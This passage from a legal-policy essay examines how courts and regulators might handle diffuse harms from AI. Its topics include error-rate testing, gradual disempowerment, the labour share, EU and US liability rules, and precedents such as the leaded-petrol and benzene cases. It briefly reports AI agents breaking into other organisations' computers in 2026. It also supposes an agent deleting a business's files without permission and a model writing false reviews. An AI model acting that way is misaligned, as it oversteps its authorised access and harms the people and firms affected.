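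This duty would make the burden of proof much lighter. Nobody can measure how much one model has damaged public knowledge, but a regulator could ask it 10,000 questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Regulators control car exhaust in a similar way, by measuring emissions rather than proving that they made a particular person ill. The test would work less well for omissions and oversimplified answers, which are hard to score. A strict limit on errors might also lead a company to make its model refuse more questions, which would send some users to worse sources.

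Critics of such a duty can object that it would let the state decide what is true. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that false statements have no constitutional protection. Canada's highest court struck down an offence of spreading false news in 1992. American courts also protect careless publishers. After two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat and needed liver transplants, a federal appeals court held in 1991 that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the First Amendment should generally protect what AI programs write, partly because users have a right to receive information.

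The objection is persuasive where the facts are disputed, as with the origins of a pandemic. It is much weaker against a duty to test a model, publish its error rate and correct mistakes that users report. American courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected. The duty has better prospects in Europe, where human rights law allows proportionate limits on speech and the EU already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to civic discourse.

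### How people could lose influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

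They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. People stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which speeds up their replacement. The companies that profit can then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The economy may grow and most people may become richer, so the loss would not show up in ordinary statistics. In the most extreme version, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

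Most of the support for this argument comes from history and analogy. Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that, among 113 countries, those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past over a longer period and found no such effect. Researchers still disagree about whether governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less.

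Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats people as passive in the face of technology. He says that it has every feedback loop making the problem worse, and society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice and organise, so a trend may stall, reverse or end in open conflict. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

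Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think unions will lose their leverage as employers need workers less. Much therefore depends on whether people act while they still have that leverage. In Jedlička's alternative, the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social disruption. His criticism would still help a defendant, because if disempowerment is only one of several plausible futures, a claimant will struggle to show that it is imminent.

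### Why a lawsuit over lost influence would fail

A defendant would first answer that everyone adopted AI voluntarily. Suppose each of 100 employers can save $1 million a year by replacing staff with software. Each replacement also costs the employers $3 million in total, spread evenly among them, because fewer people have wages to spend and fewer learn the trade. An employer that switches saves $1 million and bears only $30,000 of the cost it creates, so all 100 switch. Each then saves $1 million but loses $3 million. The employers have harmed one another, but each chose freely and lawfully, and none could easily sue over a practice it had adopted itself.

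Citizens who never chose the software face a different difficulty, because the law does not protect influence in itself. The nearest American precedent, dating from the 1960s, lets voters sue when electoral districts of unequal size make their votes count for less than other people's. If an agency lets software draft its rules, all votes may count for less than before, but they still count equally.

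German constitutional law comes closer. In rulings on European treaties in 1993 and 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that any voter may bring a complaint if parliament gives away so much power that the right to vote becomes meaningless. A voter could try to extend this argument to a parliament that handed its decisions to AI systems. But the right binds the state, not a private developer, and a minister who always follows a model's advice has not formally given up any authority.

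A court would also need a baseline for human influence. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court refused to hear claims that politicians had drawn districts to favour their own party, because it found no legal standard for how much influence each party's supporters should have. With AI, the baseline moves each year as people come to see the software they adopted the year before as normal. A benefits officer who starts work in 2026 may never have decided a case without a computer's recommendation, and so may not notice having less discretion than a predecessor had in 2016.

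### Pricing AI's part in a falling labour share

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees, is one of the few relevant numbers that governments already publish. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall towards zero if AI replaces human work. US employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The country is on track for its first full year below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster.

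A claimant would have to use one measure throughout. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) gives a different official figure, which covers only nonfarm businesses. That figure fell from 55.3% at the start of 2025 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, and was between 60% and 66% for much of the period after the Second World War. Subtracting 49.6% from 60% would mix the two measures and greatly overstate the decline.

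The arithmetic behind the labour share is simple. econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a newsletter by the economist Jared Bernstein, gives the formula:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity.

If pay rises by 3%, prices by 3% and productivity by 2%, the labour share falls by about 2%, for example from 50.6% to 49.6%. AI could affect any of these three rates, but so could many other things.

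| Rival cause | How it lowers the labour share |
|---|---|
| Tax planning | Business owners report income from their own work as profit |
| The business cycle | Profits recover faster than pay after a recession |
| Dominant firms and higher markups | Companies with few rivals keep more of each sale |
| Weaker bargaining power | Workers win smaller raises as productivity grows |
| Inflation | Prices rise faster than pay |
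| Older automation and cost-cutting | Companies produce more without hiring |

Some of these causes are probably large. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the long decline to tax planning. Roytburg reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom. New York Fed researchers found in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier cycles. But their breakdown by industry stops in 2024, so it offers little evidence about the steep fall since then.

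*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes that the income missing from workers' share went to shareholders. Dividends and interest payments rose by 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while the income of households and government rose by 72%, and companies kept most of their extra profit to reinvest. This is a weak reply to the disempowerment argument, because shareholders still own the reinvested profits.

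To attribute part of the decline in the labour share to AI, an economist would need to compare industries that use AI heavily with similar industries that don't, before and after the tools arrived. Suppose the labour share fell by 1.9 points to 49.6%, with a fall of 4 points in industries that use AI heavily, which produce 30% of national income, and 1 point elsewhere. If it would have fallen by 1 point everywhere without AI, then AI caused 3 of the 4 points in the heavy-use industries. Across the economy, that is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points, almost half of the decline.

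But the tax effect is largest in professional services, finance and health care, and the first two probably also use AI heavily. If tax planning explains 1 of the 4 points, AI's part drops to 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points. In an economy with about $33 trillion of income, that is about $200 billion a year, or roughly $1,200 for each of 160 million workers.

For the estimate to be reliable, the economist would have to show that the two groups of industries had followed the same trend before AI arrived. If copywriters who lost their jobs moved into the comparison industries and pushed down pay there, the estimate would understate AI's effect. AI can also lower the labour share without replacing anybody, by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Such a fall would be evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument but would not help a worker who says AI took her job.

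Economists have already made comparisons like this for jobs and earnings. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish records to rule out an average effect of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The two results are compatible, since a fall among young workers may have little effect on the average across all workers. Both studies' data predate the models of 2026, and neither study measured the labour share.

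## Disclosure duties, presumptions and strict liability in lawsuits

Developers hold much of the evidence that claimants lack. Chat logs show how people use a model, and internal tests may show how it affects them. The law can make a company hand over this evidence, let a court presume facts that claimants cannot prove, or remove the need to prove carelessness. Most of these rules make fault or a defect easier to prove, but claims over diffuse harms usually fail on causation.

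In an earlier example, a product slightly worsened everyone's mood and caused about 650,000 extra cases of depression among 100 million users. But it raised the risk of depression by only 13%, so the chance that it had caused any one depressed user's illness was about 12%. Suppose the product is a chatbot, and Maria, a user who became depressed, sues its developer.

### Getting the evidence

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents, data and sworn testimony from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, gives claimants evidence without changing who has to prove what. Maria would get discovery only after a judge found her complaint plausible, but the facts that would make it plausible may be in the company's files.

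Discovery can cover very large amounts of data. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York copyright cases ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

Data like this could help Maria prove causation. Suppose logs and medical records show that 2% of users, who talk to the chatbot for hours every night, have four times the normal risk of depression, while everyone else's risk is 7% higher than normal. The average increase is still about 13%. But if Maria is a heavy user, there is a 75% chance that the chatbot caused her illness, provided that heavy use leads to depression and not the reverse. Heavy users would account for almost half of the extra cases, and the lighter users who make up the rest would still have no winning claim.

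If a party has destroyed evidence, discovery cannot recover it, but a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. In a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting.

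American federal courts have a stricter test for presuming that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Since 2015, a judge has been able to tell jurors to presume this only if the party should have kept the records for a lawsuit and lost them intending to deprive the other side of them. In a 2023 trial over Google's app store, the judge let jurors infer that lost chats were unfavourable to Google because it had allowed employees' chats to delete themselves after 24 hours. But a developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone threatens to sue, runs little risk of such a finding. If a harm takes years to appear, most of the useful logs may be gone before the first complaint.

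The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would close this gap. Developers of the most powerful models would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If they could not produce these records, a court could draw an adverse inference without finding that anyone meant to hide anything. The inference would cover whether the model was defective, for instance because the developer had tested it badly, but not whether it caused Maria's depression.

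### Inferring fault from the accident

In 1863, an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that had fallen from a warehouse window in Liverpool. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but he did not need direct proof of carelessness, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Inferring negligence from the accident itself is known as res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". American claimants who rely on it generally have to show that such accidents seldom happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident. In most states, the jury may then infer negligence but does not have to.

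The doctrine helps plaintiffs prove fault. It might help a business whose files an AI agent deleted without permission. It would not help Maria, because people often become depressed without anyone being negligent. It also would not help an illustrator who lost customers, because careful competitors take customers too.

In 1944, California's highest court extended the doctrine to a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and required the doctors and nurses who had looked after him to explain what had happened. Like *Summers v. Tice*, the hunting case, this ruling helps someone who cannot tell which defendant caused an injury. But the patient could at least show that the injury had happened in the hospital.

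### Five presumptions in European law

Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives people injured by defective products some of the same access to evidence. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 law. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud.

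The directive imposes strict liability, so Maria would have to prove a defect, her damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect or the law requires. A developer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing every possible side effect.

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must take account of trade secrets, for instance by limiting who can see the documents. The company may have to compile new documents from its data and make them easy to understand. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence, so Maria might have to disclose her medical history.

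The directive also contains five rebuttable presumptions, which treat a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The last column gives examples of how a developer might do that.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Other evidence shows that the product was safe |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The breach did not make the product unsafe |
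| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect | Somebody had tampered with the product |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Something else caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The claimant could have proved it normally, or it is not likely |

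The safety rules include any legal duty to equip a product with logging, so a court can presume a defect when required logging is missing. Legislators wrote the rule about excessive difficulty with AI in mind. According to the preamble to the EU law, claimants must argue that proof is too difficult, but they don't have to prove this or explain how the AI system works. The aim was to ease the claimant's burden of proof without shifting it to the defendant.

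How much this rule helps depends on the word "likely", which the directive does not define. If it means more likely than not, the rule would change little in a country that already uses a 50% standard. It would matter more in Germany, where judges normally have to be firmly convinced.

Maria could claim under the directive because it covers medically recognised psychological damage. But a 12% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, and depression is not typical of a particular defect in a chatbot, so neither presumption about causation would help her unless disclosure showed she belonged to the high-risk group. She would also struggle to prove a defect if the chatbot worked as intended and only slightly lowered most people's mood.

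A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence suits harms that emerge slowly, because researchers may need years of data to detect a 13% increase in risk. However, the relevant time includes the whole period in which the developer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating its chatbot cannot rely only on what scientists knew at launch.

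### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from one of these kinds of damage, is not enough by itself for a claim, and neither is discrimination or an invasion of privacy. An illustrator who loses half her commissions therefore has no claim under the directive, however good her evidence.

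Claims over epistemic pollution face a further problem, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same conclusion under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish for joint pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

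A chatbot's answer is harder to classify because the software that produces it is a product. If a wrong answer about medicine makes somebody ill, a court may have to decide whether defective software or mere information caused the illness. But a reader who is only misinformed, or a citizen who loses influence, has not suffered any of the listed kinds of damage.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

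The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have covered more kinds of loss. It dealt with claims based on fault and would have applied to any damage that national law compensates, which in some countries includes lost income.

The draft would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and its system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss. Suppose a developer carelessly skipped its safety tests, and its model then wrote hundreds of false reviews of a hotel. The court could have presumed that the skipped tests led to the reviews, but the hotel would have had to prove that the reviews drove guests away, and for most diffuse harms this second link is harder to prove.

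In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) criticised the draft AI Liability Directive for relying on fault. They thought disclosure and presumptions were not enough when language models behave unpredictably, and that the risks could justify moving towards strict liability across the EU. The European Commission's revised draft, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), circulated that July and brought the text into line with the new AI Act.

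In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. The Commission was also promising to cut regulation to make European companies more competitive. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. The withdrawal leaves lost income and most other purely financial harm to the separate laws of the 27 member states.

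### American strict liability bills

Strict liability already exists in American law. Justice Roger Traynor argued for it in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, because the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. His reasoning applies well to AI companies with millions of subscribers, but it concerns who should pay for an injury once its cause is known.

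American product liability is also not always strict. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, explains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that an influential 1998 guide for judges replaced strict liability for flawed designs with a test that weighs risks against benefits, much as negligence law does. Most complaints about AI models concern their design. Whether a model is a product is also unsettled, although the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

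The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. It would cover financial and reputational injury, so unlike EU law it would not exclude the illustrator. But for most design claims she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That would be difficult, because an image generator that took less work from illustrators would probably be worse at generating images.

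Under the bill's version of res ipsa loquitur, a court could infer that a defect caused the harm if the "incident" was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. Neither Maria nor the illustrator can point to an incident. Both would have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the developer's product was a proximate cause of their loss, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the loss for the law to hold the developer responsible.

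The AI LEAD Act would do more to address the obstacles that stop people from suing. It would allow class claims and suits by state attorneys general, and it would bar terms of service that waive users' rights or restrict how they can sue. It would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a law firm briefing, warns that covering earlier harm raises concerns about fairness and due process.

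The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would shift the burden of persuasion to a developer that blames somebody else for altering its model. The developer would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count. The bill would also make developers, distributors and deployers of a defective model jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. This would help plaintiffs when several companies handle the same model, but not the travel magazine in the earlier example, because its publisher cannot tell whose model wrote the guides.

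The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would remove more of the plaintiff's burden of proof. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of fault or a defect. Harm is catastrophic if at least 100 people die, at least 500 are seriously injured, critical infrastructure is significantly disrupted or property damage reaches $1 billion. The harm can come from one event or build up over any 12 months.

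The 12-month rule means a diffuse harm could qualify. If serious depression counted as a serious injury, Maria's chatbot would easily pass the threshold, but she would still have to prove that it caused her own illness. An attorney general seeking civil penalties might do better if a court accepted a statistical estimate of the total. Crowding out would probably not qualify, because lost commissions are not property damage. If five competing chatbots seriously injured 150 people each, none would reach 500 unless a court added their victims together.

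Later proposals in Congress focus on AI agents, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents. A hack usually has a known victim and a date, so the bill would do little to help with claims of diffuse harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act may be more relevant because, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

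Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would give developers something like a burden of production on the question of fault, though to an official rather than a court. But Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, claimants could lose more than they gained. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

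### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, addresses a different weakness of liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some disasters would be too large for any developer to pay for, and no insurer would cover them, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent them. Weil would make developers pay for the risk before such a disaster happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer took that risk, the court would add punitive damages based on the disaster that could have happened.

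Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident for the same reason. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million, equal to the expected cost of the larger disaster. The claimant would not have to prove malice or recklessness, which American courts normally require for punitive damages. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened.

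Weil's proposal depends on a smaller accident that someone can prove, which diffuse harms rarely provide. A court could try to adapt it by making the chatbot's developer pay for all 650,000 cases when one heavy user wins, but the US Constitution probably forbids this. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use such damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case.

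### Innovation, contracts and users' responsibility

Opponents of these bills worry mainly about innovation. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. Ball points out that software, rocket launches and COVID vaccines all developed with some protection from liability.

Studies of other industries suggest that liability's effect on innovation depends on how much liability companies face. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that product liability encouraged American manufacturers to innovate at low and moderate levels and discouraged them only when it became very expensive. Galasso and Luo (2022) studied medical implants after lawsuits in the early 1990s raised the liability risk of companies that supplied the plastics. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the implant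 makers' own risk had not suddenly risen. Businesses that build on other companies' AI models could suffer in the same way if developers stopped serving risky customers.

Ball would rather let businesses and developers divide foreseeable risks by contract. AI systems could negotiate the terms, giving a florist generous cover and a hospital less. In exchange, the developer would be immune from other claims. He accepts that the current protection for software may not last, and he does not think contracts alone can deal with catastrophes.

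Contracts suit customers who can bargain, but a reader of Ball's essay replied that the main dispute is about injured people who have no contract with the developer. This objection is serious for diffuse harms, because neither the illustrator nor the readers of a polluted website agreed to anything. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the developer and the customer have little reason to be generous to people who take no part in the negotiation.

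ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on harm from AI agents, describes a related bargain in which companies get immunity in return for outside audits and more openness. For diffuse harms, this could be a good deal for the public, because people would give up claims that would mostly fail and get data that could reveal whether the harm exists. But companies will not agree to much auditing or openness in return for protection from claims they expect to defeat. They want immunity from strong individual claims, and the people with those claims would then lose their compensation.

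Others would put more responsibility on users. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal framework under which developers would not be responsible for third parties' misuse of their tools. This is reasonable when somebody deliberately uses a model to spread lies and the developer could not have prevented it. It makes less sense when nobody misuses anything, as in the earlier example of 100 employers, where each replaced staff for an understandable reason and the damage came from all of them doing it.

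### How mock jurors divide fault

Even if a claimant proves causation, a jury may have to divide the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that offers the system). The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

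Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 36% gave the AI system some of the blame at least once, producing 97 divisions of fault that blamed the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they moved its whole share to the deployer in only about a quarter of the 97. In the other 71, they moved some of it to the user, the victim or both. Part of this was rescaling, since the remaining shares have to rise when one party drops out. After allowing for that, participants still gave the victim or user extra blame in 27% of cases.

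Three participants began with the same division for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows how they divided it the second time and what the victim would collect on a $100,000 loss if the user had no money.

| Victim / deployer / user | If the deployer pays only its own share | If the deployer is jointly and severally liable |
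|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the last stage, the researchers taught most participants a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. These participants saw the payment amounts as they answered. Few adjusted their findings to get round the rule, as jurors who sympathised with a victim might. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned such a rule. After statistical adjustment, the rules made a result that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

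Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 cases.

Unlike a real jury, the participants read short descriptions, heard no lawyers and did not discuss the case with one another. Every description also had a known victim and a specific event. In a lawsuit over polluted information, the users might be millions of people whom nobody can identify, so under proportionate liability the claimant could not collect damages for any share of fault that jurors assigned to them.

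## How much proof a regulator needs before it acts

Maria loses her lawsuit because there is only a 12% chance that the chatbot caused her depression. A regulator examining the same chatbot could ask whether 650,000 extra cases of depression among 100 million users is a risk worth reducing, without having to decide what caused Maria's. But companies can challenge a regulator's rules in court, and American judges have disagreed about how much evidence the regulator must then produce about both the harm and the remedy it chose.

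### Lead in petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines more efficient. By the early 1970s, cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but people also got it from food, and some small children got it from eating flaking paint. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon, and the industry sued.

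In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an EPA rule on a fuel additive by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies said this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Judge Skelly Wright disagreed, noting that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify a rule. The decision rule p > C1/(C1 + C2) works the same way. If p is the probability of harm, C1 is the loss from regulating needlessly, and C2 is the loss from failing to prevent the harm, then a larger C2 lowers the probability needed to justify acting.

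Wright also explained why better proof was unavailable. Cars had emitted lead at that rate for 20 years at most, while the harm might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed the same air, so researchers had no control group. Lead came from several sources, and poisoning people in an experiment would have been unethical. Wright therefore did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but he ruled out "hunches or wild guesses". Research on diffuse AI harms faces all of these problems except the ethical one.

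One company argued that EPA had to show that car emissions were dangerous on their own. Wright imagined a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the combined 60 is. If EPA had to judge each source separately, it could never regulate either one. This reasoning would help a regulator in a case like the travel magazine's, where no single developer was a but-for cause.

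Later evidence supported EPA's rule on leaded petrol. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead level had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The rule had let scientists make a comparison they couldn't make before. But one success doesn't show that regulators who act early are usually right. The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the statute, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) American judges have interpreted statutes for themselves. An agency that wanted to act on uncertain evidence about AI would now need clearer permission from Congress.

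### One in a billion and one in a thousand

The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter four years later, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Scientists knew that high exposures caused leukaemia but had little evidence about exposures below 10. OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

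Five justices rejected the rule, but not all for the same reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, held that a safe workplace does not have to be free of all risk, so OSHA had to find a significant risk before regulating. He wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide about risks in between.

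An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the workforce and the risk stayed the same, that would be 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one worker in 2,000. This is half of Stevens's higher figure and 500,000 times his lower one, so OSHA could perhaps have called the risk significant even on the industry's estimate. But it refused to rely on the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective limit.

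Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". OSHA could regulate a one-in-a-thousand risk if the evidence made it more likely than not that the risk was that large. It didn't have to show that a worker would more likely than not fall ill. In Maria's example, the chatbot makes 6.5 users in every 1,000 depressed. A regulator with similar powers and good trial data could probably meet this test, even though depression is less serious than death and almost none of those users could win a lawsuit.

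The plurality also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it would not let the agency make industry prove that benzene was safe. Stevens noted that Congress had shifted that burden to industry in some laws about toxic substances, but not in this one.

OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time estimating that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The Benzene case therefore produced a much better justification for the rule, but workers remained under the old limit for the nine years between OSHA's first attempt and the 1987 rule.

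Stevens's examples also give the odds for one person, which can make a diffuse harm look trivial. A one-in-a-million risk of death is far below his higher figure, but if everyone in a country of 340 million people faced it, about 340 would die.

### A known poison and a failed ban

It was already well established that asbestos kills when the Fifth Circuit decided *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA had spent ten years studying asbestos and reviewed more than 100 studies before it banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life.

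The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban because the Toxic Substances Control Act required the "least burdensome" rule that would control the risk adequately. EPA had compared a ban with no further regulation. The court said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and estimated the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban. EPA had also refused to consider the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

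Some parts of the ban were very expensive. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would have saved about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life saved. EPA replied that it had counted only the lives saved by 2000 and that lives saved later would justify the cost. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can justify a ban regardless of its cost. They pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA's calculations ended.

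This criticism of EPA was fair, because the agency could have used a longer period. A regulator would find it much harder to answer for a slow AI harm. If mistrust of the news takes 30 years to build up, most of the benefit of acting now comes in years for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

Nakayama (1992) praised the decision as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation, and the figures for pipe support that view. But the ruling also overturned parts of the ban that cost much less per life saved. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* explains that the 1989 rule now bans only new uses. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under that authority, and people long considered the law ineffective in practice. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos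 still imported, in 2024.

An AI regulator under a law like the old one would do better to start by requiring logging or disclosure than by imposing a ban. Mild rules are easier to justify, and they could produce the evidence needed for stricter ones.

### The greenhouse gas finding and its repeal

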